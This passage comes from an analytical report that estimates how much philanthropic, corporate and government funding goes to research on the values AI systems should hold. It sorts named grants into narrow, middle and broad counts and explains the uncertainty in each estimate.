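The fund divides its evaluators into a Main Track, a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. The last two are named after values that the fund hopes its grants will support in the world, and evaluators freely recommended grants outside their own track's theme. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended about $1 million for Principles of Intelligence, which supports research on how intelligent systems work, and the Fairness Track's evaluators recommended $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The two tracks' combined $15.8 million, or 46 per cent of the total,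 is therefore not a measure of spending on research into the values AI should hold.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) takes a better approach, giving a minimum and a maximum for each cause. An analyst looked at the websites of 89 recipients and assigned one or two causes to each recipient. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on the cause, and the maximum adds the whole grant of any organisation that might. For AI as a whole, the two figures are close, at $28.2 million and $30.6 million.

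The same method works for the three counts. Nearly all the grants are for general support, so the sorter has to go by what each organisation mainly does. Some examples show where the difficulties lie:

| Recipient | Amount | Smallest count it belongs in | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | Narrow | Works on how the public can share in decisions about AI |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | Narrow | Studies what people value and how AI could follow it |
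| EthicsNet Creed.Space | $80,000 | Narrow | Lets users choose the principles an assistant follows |
| Plurality Institute | $100,000 | Middle, perhaps narrow | Studies cooperation among people who disagree |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | $83,000 | Middle, perhaps narrow | Tests and trains models for concern about animals |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | Middle | Studies conflict and cooperation between AI systems |
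| Modeling Cooperation | $66,000 | Broad, perhaps middle | Models competition between AI developers |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $706,000 | Broad, perhaps middle | Studies systems made up of many people and AIs |
| Cornell University, Responsible AI Lab | $170,000 | Broad | Works on fairness |
| METR | $548,000 | None | Tests what models are able to do |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | None | Screens orders for dangerous DNA |

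The narrow count is $424,000 with only the clear cases and $607,000 with the doubtful ones included, or 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of the fund's recommendations. A stricter classification could lower the narrow count by moving the Meaning Alignment Institute to the middle count, since much of its work is on methods for eliciting values.

The middle count runs from $807,000 to about $1.7 million, or 2.4 to 5.1 per cent. Most of the gap depends on whether to count a grant to the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, some of whose members helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. That grant is bigger than the whole narrow count. The upper figure also includes $166,000 for a team at the research group Rethink Priorities that has worked on whether AI systems could be conscious.

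The broad count is much larger because it includes governance. Eighteen organisations that do policy research received $7.5 million, which brings the broad count to about $9.9 million, or 29 per cent of the fund's recommendations. Another nine mainly campaign, report on AI companies or give legal and political support. Strictly speaking, this is not research, but general support often pays for research and campaigning together. Including all of their $6.5 million raises the broad count to $16.4 million, or 48 per cent.

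### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's grants affect the total far more, but very few of the best-known ones concern values. The grants to Resolution and Redwood are for technical safety. So is $737,000 for interpretability research in the list that Coefficient published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Under risks from advanced AI, the same list includes $3.6 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study AI trends and impacts. That grant belongs in the broad count. Part of Epoch AI's funding may belong there too, since Epoch is adding programmes on the economics of AI.

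Until recently, Coefficient's main donors seem to have been largely unwilling to fund research on the moral status of AI. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of that field, reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, now appears open to funding it on Coefficient's recommendation.

Subtracting the technical safety team's $157 million from the $409 million in the bulletin leaves $252 million, which is a rough ceiling for the broad count. That amount includes governance research, but also security work, career training and grants on other catastrophic risks, so the true broad figure must be well below it.

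On the narrow count, Coefficient probably spends less on values than the $5 million to $7 million it would spend if its share matched the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backs many small and unusual projects, whereas much of Coefficient's money goes to technical laboratories and training programmes. However, a single private grant of a few million dollars could change the answer, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

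### Funds with a relevant purpose

The purposes of two smaller funders clearly fall within the middle count. Longview runs a private fund on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Its managers have sometimes called it the Digital Minds Fund and at other times the Digital Sentience Fund. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) invites work on the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems and on how society might respond. It says the question of what it would mean for a model to experience something as good or bad is especially neglected.

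A few of these grants could belong in the narrow count, because Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* lists "model character" among its technical topics, and a model's character includes its values. Longview does not publish the fund's size. If the fund made up 2 to 10 per cent of the $60 million that Longview directed in 2025, it gave $1.2 million to $6 million, but those percentages are guesses.

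Macroscopic probably spends more. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists its aims as preventing conflict, for instance through cooperative AI, preventing malevolent people from misusing AI, and improving AI welfare. Past recipients include New York University's programme on mind, ethics and policy, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and what it calls reason and democracy, so the bulletin's row for it may include some money unrelated to AI. The $100 million for 2026 is an even less reliable measure of grants, because Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a sum of that size as covering investments as well.

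If Macroscopic divided its grants equally among cooperation, AI welfare, misuse, democracy and animals, two-fifths of the money, or $12 million, would be in the middle count. The true amount could easily be 50% lower or higher. A lower amount is somewhat more likely, because Manifund found that governance was the only AI programme listed on Macroscopic's staff page.

Regranting can distort this part of the count much more than it distorts the safety total. In 2021, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, Macroscopic committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation then awarded the same laboratory $500,000 for 2021 to 2025. If that money came out of Macroscopic's commitment, total giving was $18 million, and adding all three amounts would count $500,000 twice. None of the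 three amounts shows what Macroscopic spent in 2025. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund ran a joint call on digital sentience in 2025, so the totals for Longview and Macroscopic may include some of the same grants.

The general safety funds add little to the total. The Transformative AI Fund, which succeeds the Long-Term Future Fund, expects a small minority of its grants to go to digital sentience and "flourishing futures" (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

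### A range for 2025

Put together, these figures give the following ranges for the funders in the bulletin, before any allowance for grants that pay for several years of work:

| Count | Low | High | Share of the $566 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.4 million | $10 million | 0.1 to 1.8 per cent |
| Middle | $8 million | $48 million | 1.4 to 8.5 per cent |
| Broad | $110 million | $285 million | 19 to 50 per cent |

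The low narrow figure includes only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three clear grants and assumes that no other funder gave anything. The high figure applies that fund's maximum share, 1.8 per cent, to every funder. Coefficient's record suggests that the true figure is a few million dollars, well below the top of the range.

For the middle count, the low estimate is the sum of $6 million from Macroscopic, $1.2 million from Longview and the clear cases at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The high estimate includes $18 million from Macroscopic, $6 million from Longview and an assumed 5.1 per cent from everyone else. Macroscopic and Longview account for 16 per cent of the money in the 2025 column but about 90 per cent of the low estimate, and neither publishes the amounts used for that estimate. A grant list from Macroscopic with amounts and dates would narrow the range more than any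 further sorting.

The broad count depends mostly on Coefficient. The low figure assumes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lower share, 29 per cent, also holds for the other funders, except that Coefficient's share is half that and Macroscopic's is two-fifths. The high figure counts all of Macroscopic's grants and 48 per cent of everyone else's, including the campaigners.

These shares are not a good basis for estimating how the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 will be divided, because Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is sixteen times the highest estimate for the narrow count and is for technical research. The middle count could grow quickly if Macroscopic meets its target and Good Ventures starts paying for work on digital minds, but the public lists show no sign of similar growth in research on which values AI should hold.

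## Announced programmes and pledged shares

The funders in the last section mostly publish their grants one by one. Large foundations and AI companies more often announce a programme, giving its purpose and total funding but naming few recipients, or promise to give away part of their shares. These sums are much bigger and much harder to trace to individual researchers.

The formula for splitting grants also works for announced programmes. But the fraction included in each count depends on who gets the money, and funders usually announce the total before choosing most of the recipients.

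### A fund from 2017

In January 2017 a group of donors created the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) describes the fund's purpose as applying the humanities, the social sciences and other disciplines to the development of AI. According to GeekWire, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million each.

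The first grants came later that year. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT* reports that the two universities and seven smaller projects shared $7.6 million, or 28 per cent of the fund. If the donors meant the whole $27 million to last three years, the fund would have spent an average of $9 million a year, or $5.4 million a year if they meant it to last five. Farquhar's forecast for the entire AI safety field in 2017 was $10.5 million, so this one fund was on a similar scale.

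The fund, announced in 2017, belongs in the broad count. Harvard Law School describes an emphasis on applied research and education, and the two main recipients were university centres with many interests. Some of their work surely concerned who should decide how AI behaves, but the totals don't list it separately. The fund now matters mostly as a precedent, because a current yearly figure shouldn't include money announced that long ago.

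### Humanity AI

The largest programme of this kind today is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, launched in 2025. The MacArthur Foundation describes it as a five-year, $500 million initiative, or $100 million a year if the partners spend evenly. That is about 18 per cent of the total in Manifund's table of AI safety funders for 2025.

The partners' five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each partner has promised grants in at least one of them, so a foundation could keep its promise by funding only work on AI in schools.

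Partners make their own grants, which they call "aligned", and also pay into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. Adding the two together would count twice what the partners pay into the fund.

The pooled fund's first announcement was for $18 million. Of this, $8 million went to 12 organisations and $10 million was for an open call that had not yet begun. The table sorts the $8 million by the descriptions in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

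| Recipient | Amount | Smallest count it belongs in | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Civics (Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America) | $3,000,000 | Broad, perhaps narrow | Giving communities a voice in how AI develops |
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Broad | Policy research on labour, climate and government |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Broad | Policy analysis |
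| Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | Broad | Research led by communities |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Broad | Joint research by companies, academics and others |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Broad, if advocacy counts | Civil rights and liberties |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Broad, if advocacy counts | Accountability for digital harms |
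| TechEquity | $500,000 | Broad, if advocacy counts | Holding technology companies to account |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Broad, if practical guidance counts | Advice to colleges on adopting AI |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Broad, if journalism counts | Equipping reporters who cover AI |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | None | Art and technology about memory |

AI Civics is the only serious candidate for the narrow count. Its central question is how communities can direct the creation and use of AI, which is a question about who decides. In that respect it resembles the AI & Democracy Foundation, which the narrow count includes among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. But the first phase of AI Civics consists of gatherings in public libraries. If people there mostly discuss how their own schools and employers use AI, the project has little to do with the values a model should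 hold.

The language around these grants suggests a closer connection to AI values research. Michele Jawando, president of the Omidyar Network, listed "whose values shape it" among the most important decisions about AI. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* quotes one of the foundation's programme officers on making sure that choices about AI reflect society's deepest values. A keyword search for "values" would find both statements but would probably miss AI Civics, whose description doesn't contain the word.

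The open call is even less likely to help. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, but excludes projects that are mainly research. The coalition wants community-led work in education, labour and the economy, or the arts and humanities. Two of its examples come close to fitting the middle count: an assembly of educators that sets guidelines for AI in schools, and tests of AI systems designed around communities that developers overlook. The first is mostly about how people use AI, but its methods might carry over to research on AI's values.

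Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on 10 September with a deadline of 21 October, so this money can pay for little or no work in 2026. The coalition will pay each grant in full at the start where feasible, so payments could be concentrated in 2027, although the work can last up to three years.

The aligned grants are harder to track because each partner publishes its own. The MacArthur Foundation has announced $10 million in aligned grants, separate from the $10 million in the open call. Three recipients get $2 million each: the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution for its work on AI policy, and the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth gets $1 million for research on AI's effects on the economy and workforce, which fits the broad count exactly. New America gets $1 million for international dialogues, and the Pulitzer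 Center gets $1 million to support journalists. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group gets $500,000 to build AI infrastructure for civil society, which falls outside all three counts. Data & Society gets $500,000 for civic engagement and public conversations about AI, the only grant here that might fit the narrow count.

A grant in the Ford Foundation's database shows two further difficulties. In July 2025, Ford approved $250,000 for the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Despite the lab's name, the grant's stated purpose is to assess what new technology, especially AI, means for justice and democracy, so it adds $125,000 a year to the broad count and perhaps nothing to the narrow one. Ford also approved the grant before the coalition launched. The partners promised new investment, but an outsider can't easily tell a new grant from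 one a foundation would have made anyway.

The open call, the first pooled grants and MacArthur's grants together come to $28 million, under 6 per cent of the pledge. If the other 94 per cent turned out to be similar, the yearly flow would divide as follows:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of the $28 million | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| Highest share of the $28 million | 12.5% | 16% | 96% |
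| Yearly flow from a $100 million programme | $0 to $12.5 million | $0 to $16 million | $45 million to $96 million |

The highest narrow share includes the full amounts of AI Civics and MacArthur's grant to Data & Society, $3.5 million in total. The high figure for the middle count adds a tenth of the open call. The lowest broad share excludes the open call, advocacy, journalism, practical guidance and the international dialogues, while the highest excludes only Kinfolk Tech and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

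$12.5 million is almost certainly too high. It assumes that the coalition will keep making grants like AI Civics at the same rate for five years, and that all the money goes to the question of who should decide. If only a quarter did, the narrow count would include $3.1 million a year. If the coalition made no more such grants, all of the $3.5 million spread over five years would come to $0.7 million a year. A $500 million pledge for AI and the public good may therefore provide $3 million a year or less for research into the values AI should hold, and possibly nothing.

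Amounts announced for a single year don't need to be divided by years, but they still need to be sorted by purpose. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which is not a founding partner of Humanity AI, committed $75.8 million to AI for public purposes in 2025. The first grant it lists is for software that models carbon in the ocean, which is a use of AI for a good cause rather than a study of what AI should value. A total that mixes the two can't be placed in any of the three counts without going through the list of grants.

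### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs the Humanities and AI Virtual Institute. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced $11 million for up to 23 teams, or about $480,000 each. If the projects last two or three years, that is $3.7 million to $5.5 million a year.

Nearly all of the teams will use AI to study the humanities. A group at Oxford will read papyrus scrolls without unrolling them, one in Mainz will transcribe historical shorthand, and one at Dartmouth will look for archaeological sites in satellite images. A team at the University of Kentucky will build a chatbot that lets scholars explore what early popes wrote about morality and justice, but this is a history project despite its moral subject. The project closest to values research is at Cornell, where a team will develop benchmarks for models that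 faithfully reflect particular cultures and periods. That could count as measuring a model's values. If the project receives the average amount, including it would add $160,000 a year to the middle count if it lasts three years, or $480,000 if it lasts one.

Schmidt Sciences has since ruled out changing direction for at least one round. Its *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP*, a call for proposals, offers 15 to 25 awards of $100,000 to $800,000. It excludes research on the ethics, policy and governance of AI, and projects that are mainly critiques of AI, though it notes that later rounds may focus on such topics. Under these limits, the round could cost between $1.5 million and $20 million, none of which should fall within the narrow count.

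A small exception is one of 11 short projects in a separate set of awards, Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026). It uses James Baldwin's writings to examine how language models represent, distort or erase moral and social values. The project belongs in the middle count, and its methods could inform decisions about which values a model should show. The other ten cover subjects such as Roman board games, Akkadian texts and communication with plants.

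### Templeton grants on AI and morality

The John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on science, religion and character, pays for more work on morality than most funders do. Its AI grants and those of its sister organisation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, can have similar titles but belong in different counts. The yearly figures for the first two grants below assume that they last three years.

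| Project and institution | Amount | A year | Smallest count it belongs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing character virtues with AI conversational agents (Purdue) | $3,591,675 | $1,197,000 | Broad |
| Moral virtues and human flourishing in the age of AI (California, Irvine) | $257,797 | $86,000 | Broad, perhaps narrow |
| Virtuous AI? (Graduate Theological Union) | $445,000 | $148,000 | Broad, perhaps middle |
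| Moral skill and artificial intelligence (Australian National University) | $233,680 | $78,000 | Broad |

The first two grants come from a list of 84 that the John Templeton Foundation published for the first half of 2025. The Purdue project is about using chatbots to improve people's character, so the virtues are those of the users. It is fourteen times the size of the Irvine grant, and if it were included in the narrow count because of the words "virtues" and "AI", it would far outweigh the real candidates.

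The Graduate Theological Union project, which began in July 2022, studied how AI affects human virtue and whether AI could be virtuous. The second question is close to the question of AI's moral status. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian project studied whether people lose their skill at moral judgement when they hand decisions to machines. The project ended in June 2024, so it adds nothing to a figure for 2025.

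Other Templeton projects match the subject better. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supports a team that will distil the values people hold, then write a "moral parliament" algorithm to compute a compromise among them. Both tasks belong in the middle count. Another project, supported by the John Templeton Foundation, will bring computer scientists together with philosophers, social scientists and theologians to ask how human values should guide AI development. Its premise is that current practice treats values in a minimal, behaviourist way. This work belongs in the narrow count, although the money mainly funds two meetings and a survey of existing scholarship, which cost little.

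A much larger sum may come from the John Templeton Foundation, whose *Intelligence* announces more than $60 million in grants over three years from 2026, or about $20 million a year. The grants cover intelligence of every kind, including that of cells, bees and forests. Only one of the four themes is mainly about the future, with questions about who should steer AI and how to design for wisdom and flourishing. If the themes got equal shares, that one would receive $5 million a year. If half of this went to work in the middle count and a fifth to work in the narrow one, the amounts would be $2.5 million and $1 million a year. Those fractions are guesses and could easily be zero, because the foundation could spend the theme's whole budget on brain implants and forecasts of superintelligence.

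### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation is easy to classify because the middle count includes cooperation between AI systems by definition, but avoiding double counting is hard.

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with the $15 million commitment from Macroscopic described earlier. That would be $3 million a year if spread over five years, or $1.5 million a year over ten. The foundation's individual grants are modest. One of the newer grants it lists provides $150,974 over 2024 and 2025, or roughly $75,000 a year, for research on how AI systems can adapt quickly and safely to new teammates.

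A newer fund would speed this up. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a listing on a site for grant-seekers, describes $10 million for research on the risks of large populations of interacting AI agents. That is $3.3 million to $5 million a year if the money lasts two or three years. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. Each may report its own contribution, and the estimate for AI safety funders already includes Macroscopic's commitment. The foundation's grants are useful for checking how much funding for cooperation work reaches researchers, but adding them to the funders' own figures would count much of the money twice.

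Put on a yearly basis, in millions of dollars, the current programmes compare like this:

| Programme | Yearly flow | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | 100 | 0 to 12.5 | 0 to 16 | 45 to 96 |
| Schmidt humanities institute, 2025 round | 3.7 to 5.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Templeton intelligence programme | 20 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 5 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 4.8 to 8 | 0 | 4.8 to 8 | 4.8 to 8 |
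| **Total** | **129 to 134** | **0 to 13.5** | **4.8 to 27** | **50 to 110** |

These flows are for a typical year of each programme, not for 2025, when most had hardly started. Only the Cooperative AI Foundation has a middle-count figure clearly above zero, and it also overlaps most with other records.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Humanity AI's partners promised money, while the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, mainly has shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the foundation's holding at about $130 billion, most of it the paper value of a 26 per cent stake in the business. That implies the whole company was worth $500 billion when it restructured in October 2025. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* gives $130 billion as the value of the company itself, but a 26 per cent stake would then be worth only about $34 billion.

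At the time of the restructuring, the foundation pledged to spend $25 billion but published no timetable. In 2025 it launched a $50 million fund for American non-profits and made a first round of grants worth $40.5 million, about 0.03 per cent of the value of its shares. The Chronicle reported that the head of the James Irvine Foundation, which supports low-income workers in California, called that "an embarrassingly small amount".

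In March 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.8 per cent of the $130 billion. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to meet. Because the year runs from March, counting the full amount as 2026 spending would slightly overstate that year's total.

Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, restated the mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. The plans focus on areas other than research on values, though such research would fit that mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would go to life sciences and health, and to softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. By October the OpenAI Foundation listed three initial programmes: life sciences, AI resilience,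 and civil society and philanthropy. It describes the resilience programme as supporting practical technical solutions.

A forecast in Manifund's bulletin puts the foundation's 2026 funding for AI safety at $250 million. That would be part of the $1 billion, and most of it would presumably go to technical work.

The civil society money is easier to examine because the recipients are named. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second $50 million for 163 non-profits in October 2026, about $307,000 each on average. A legal aid office in California is trying out AI for client intake, a jazz workshop in Nashville plans to make its concert archive searchable, and a newsroom in Honolulu uses AI to search public records. The grants are unrestricted, and some recipients want local people to help shape the tools. Almost none of this is research on AI and society, so very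 little of the $50 million belongs even in the broad count.

One older grant from the same non-profit, made under its former name, concerns morality directly. It gave researchers at Duke University $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year, to work on "making moral AI", and ended in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’* describes the aim as algorithms that predict people's moral judgements. The lead researcher, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, told TechCrunch that he could not discuss the work. The grant belongs in the middle count, and perhaps in the narrow one if the team also asked which judgements an AI should follow.

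### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledge

Anthropic plans a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5 per cent of its shares. Stockholders still have to approve it, and the company has not decided what the fund will pay for. Every $100 billion of Anthropic's market value would add $5 billion to the fund, so even a modest yearly payout could exceed what most foundations in this field spend in total.

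Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Assuming they together own a tenth of the company, which is not a reported figure, the pledge covers 8 per cent of the company and is worth more than the fund.

Personal pledges are also harder to trace. Each founder can choose when to give and through whom. American donors often use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but federal law sets no minimum yearly payout for each account. The charity also need not publish which account paid for which grant. A founder could therefore fulfil the whole pledge before any researcher received a dollar. Money that went through Coefficient Giving or Longview instead would already be in those funders' totals.

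### From share value to yearly spending

For all three holdings the calculation is:

yearly spending on values = share value × yearly payout × fraction on values

If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 1 per cent of $130 billion in shares each year, it would make $1.3 billion in grants. If half of 1 per cent of those grants went to work on which values AI should hold, that would add $6.5 million a year to the narrow count.

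No record fixes the last factor, and the first two can change quickly. The following assumptions are meant to be wide without being absurd:

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares | $65 billion | $130 billion | $260 billion |
| Value of Anthropic as a whole | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Yearly payout | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Fraction in the narrow count | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

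The high payout is the share of assets that American law broadly requires private foundations to distribute each year, though the OpenAI Foundation does not fall under that rule. The highest fraction is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's maximum narrow share. The central fraction has only weak support, from the Duke grant. The grant's yearly amount was about 0.8 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's $40.5 million round, and the grant may not belong in the narrow count.

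| Holding | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $325,000 | $6.5 million | $234 million |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $125,000 | $2.5 million | $90 million |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $200,000 | $4 million | $144 million |
| **Total a year** | **$650,000** | **$13 million** | **$468 million** |

The highest total is 720 times the lowest, which is the product of a factor of 4 from the value of the shares, 10 from the payout and 18 from the fraction spent on values research. News reports concentrate on the share price, which affects the total least. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake doubled in value and nothing else changed, the central total would rise by half. Raising the fraction spent on values research from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent for all three holdings would more than triple the central total.

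The low total is more likely than the high one. To reach the high total, both companies would have to be worth far more than in the central case, which could happen together because optimism about AI raises the value of both. But all the givers would also have to pay out at five times the central rate and take an unusual interest in values, and the OpenAI Foundation's current programmes suggest that it has no such interest. Spending could even fall below the low total if Anthropic's stockholders turned the fund down or the fund's managers spent everything on medicine.

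The middle count could gain much more, mainly because AI welfare and cooperation attract larger grants than questions about whose values should prevail. At the central estimates of share value and payout, the three holdings would distribute $2.6 billion a year. If 1.4 to 8.5 per cent of that went to work in the middle count, as it does at the AI safety funders, the count would gain $36 million to $221 million a year. Those percentages are probably too high for a foundation whose first priority is curing diseases.

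Because of delays, all of these figures are poor guides to spending over the next year or two. Company insiders usually have to wait some months after a stock market listing before they can sell shares, and large holders tend to sell gradually to avoid pushing the price down. A new fund then has to hire staff, choose its purposes and invite applications. Even the OpenAI Foundation, which already had a board and a small grant programme, took about five months to get from its $25 billion commitment to its first $1 billion spending plan.

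The 2025 amount can be calculated directly from actual payments. The OpenAI Foundation's $40.5 million round had almost no connection with values research, the last year of the Duke grant was worth at most $333,000, and Anthropic's fund had paid out nothing. The pledged shares, worth well over $100 billion, therefore add between zero and $333,000 to the narrow count for that year.

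## Government award databases and budgets

Governments spend far more on AI research than foundations do, and they publish more about their spending. American law, for example, requires agencies to list their grant payments on one searchable website. But the records classify spending by agency, recipient or branch of technology, so they don't show how much goes to research into the values AI should hold.

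### Five hundred computing grants

The most useful attempt to sort public AI grants by purpose is the Federation of American Scientists' study of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The analysts ran nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (reinforcement learning), through NSF's online award search, limited to the computing directorate. The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, or about 5,000 in all. They kept it broad because they could discard irrelevant grants later but would never see any that the search missed.

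They then gave every grant a random number and kept the 100 lowest in each year. For these 500 grants they read the title and abstract, chose a main research direction, and sometimes added a second or third. Projects that made AI more capable went under "capabilities", together with shared resources such as university computing clusters. Projects that used existing AI to study something else, such as rainfall, went under "applications". Grants that turned out not to be about AI went under "other" and dropped out of the calculation. The remaining four categories made up trustworthy AI:

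| Category | Share of AI money | Smallest count it belongs in |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None |
| Interpretability | About 2% | None |
| Fairness | About 2% | Broad |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, 5 or 6% in 2022 | None, usually |
| All four, by main aim | 10 to 15% | |
| All four, with secondary aims | About 18% | |

None of these categories is for values, so a study of whose values a chatbot should follow might have gone under fairness or "other". Putting it under "other" would have removed it from the AI total.

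Fairness is therefore the only part of the study that gives a figure for any of the three counts. The 2 per cent applies only to NSF's computing directorate, whose AI budget NSF put at $342 million for 2024, so fairness research comes to about $7 million a year. Applying the same share to all of NSF's AI spending, which was nearly $800 million a year at the time, would give $16 million. Either figure may be too high now, since the AI focus areas that NITRD published in May 2026 don't mention fairness.

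The study also shows that a list of named programmes can miss much of the spending. NSF's dedicated programmes on trustworthy AI cost about $20 million a year. If 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money went to the subject, spending on it was between $34 million and $120 million, depending on the AI total used. Counting only the programmes would have captured between a sixth and three-fifths of that, because the rest went out through ordinary grants.

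### How far a small sample can mislead

The analysts posted their sorted list, so anyone could reread the 500 abstracts and make the narrow, middle and broad counts. The result would be rough because values grants are rare and the sample is small.

If a reader finds 2 values grants among the 100 sampled for one year, the estimated share is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7 per cent. If the true share were 7 per cent, a random draw of 100 grants would contain 2 or fewer about one time in forty, and if it were 0.2 per cent, a draw would contain 2 or more about as rarely. Applied to $342 million, the interval runs from less than $1 million to $24 million a year.

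Removing the grants that aren't about AI makes the estimate less precise. If only 60 of the 100 were about AI, and 2 of those were values grants, values grants could make up anywhere from 0.4 to 11.5 per cent of AI grants. Pooling the five years would make the estimate more precise, but it would hide any change over time. Ten values grants among 500 would put the share between 1 and 3.7 per cent. If none of the 500 were values grants, the true share could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

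The same problem affects the study's own results. Privacy research appears to have grown at least fivefold, but if the sample contained one privacy grant in 2018 and six in 2022, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The rise may well be real, but a sample this small can't establish it.

These ranges apply to the number of grants, and the amount of money is more uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, found that the average US federal AI grant between 2013 and 2024 was $710,000, while the median was $304,000. A small number of large awards therefore hold much of the money, and a random sample of 100 will miss most of them. It would be better to read every large grant and sample only the small ones.

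### Notices and payments

Grant abstracts describe projects an agency has already chosen. Before choosing them, the agency publishes a notice inviting applications, which sets out what it wants to fund and how it will judge proposals. Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 notices published between 2009 and 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use.

They then checked whether shorter records would have led them to the same grants. Only 68 of the 407 (17 per cent) had an AI term in the summary on the government's grants website. For the 2024 fiscal year, they also searched 31,508 payment records from 55 grant programmes with AI notices. For 19 of the programmes, about a third, no payment record contained an AI term.

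The gap exists mainly because a notice can run to many pages while a payment record may be a line of jargon. For instance, the US housing department gave public housing officials money to reduce crime, and some bought cameras with facial recognition. The department's payment records mention neither the cameras nor the software. Many notices only suggest using AI, so a missing term can also mean that nobody used it.

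The 407 notices divide as follows:

| What the notice does | Notices |
|---|---|
| Funds research on AI | 124 |
| Suggests AI as a tool for some other goal | 109 |
| Funds AI education and training | 108 |
| Funds an AI tool as a main result | 60 |
| Encourages work with AI businesses | 6 |

Hardly any of this is about values. The clearest example Bateyko and Levy mention is a 2023 call from the National Endowment for the Humanities for research on the ethical implications of AI. That call could have funded work in any of the three counts. Only nine of the notices set conditions on how recipients could use AI.

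The collection leaves out defence and intelligence agencies by design. It also contains nothing from NSF or the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest public funders of research, probably because they host their notices elsewhere. The study's lesson about short records probably applies to them too, but its numbers can't be scaled up to cover them.

### European calls that mention ethics

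The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* describes a similar study by the research company Eticas, which looked at EU calls for proposals from 2007 to 2020. Of those related to AI, 30.3 per cent mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. More than 20 per cent went to programmes for developing technology with no clear area of application.

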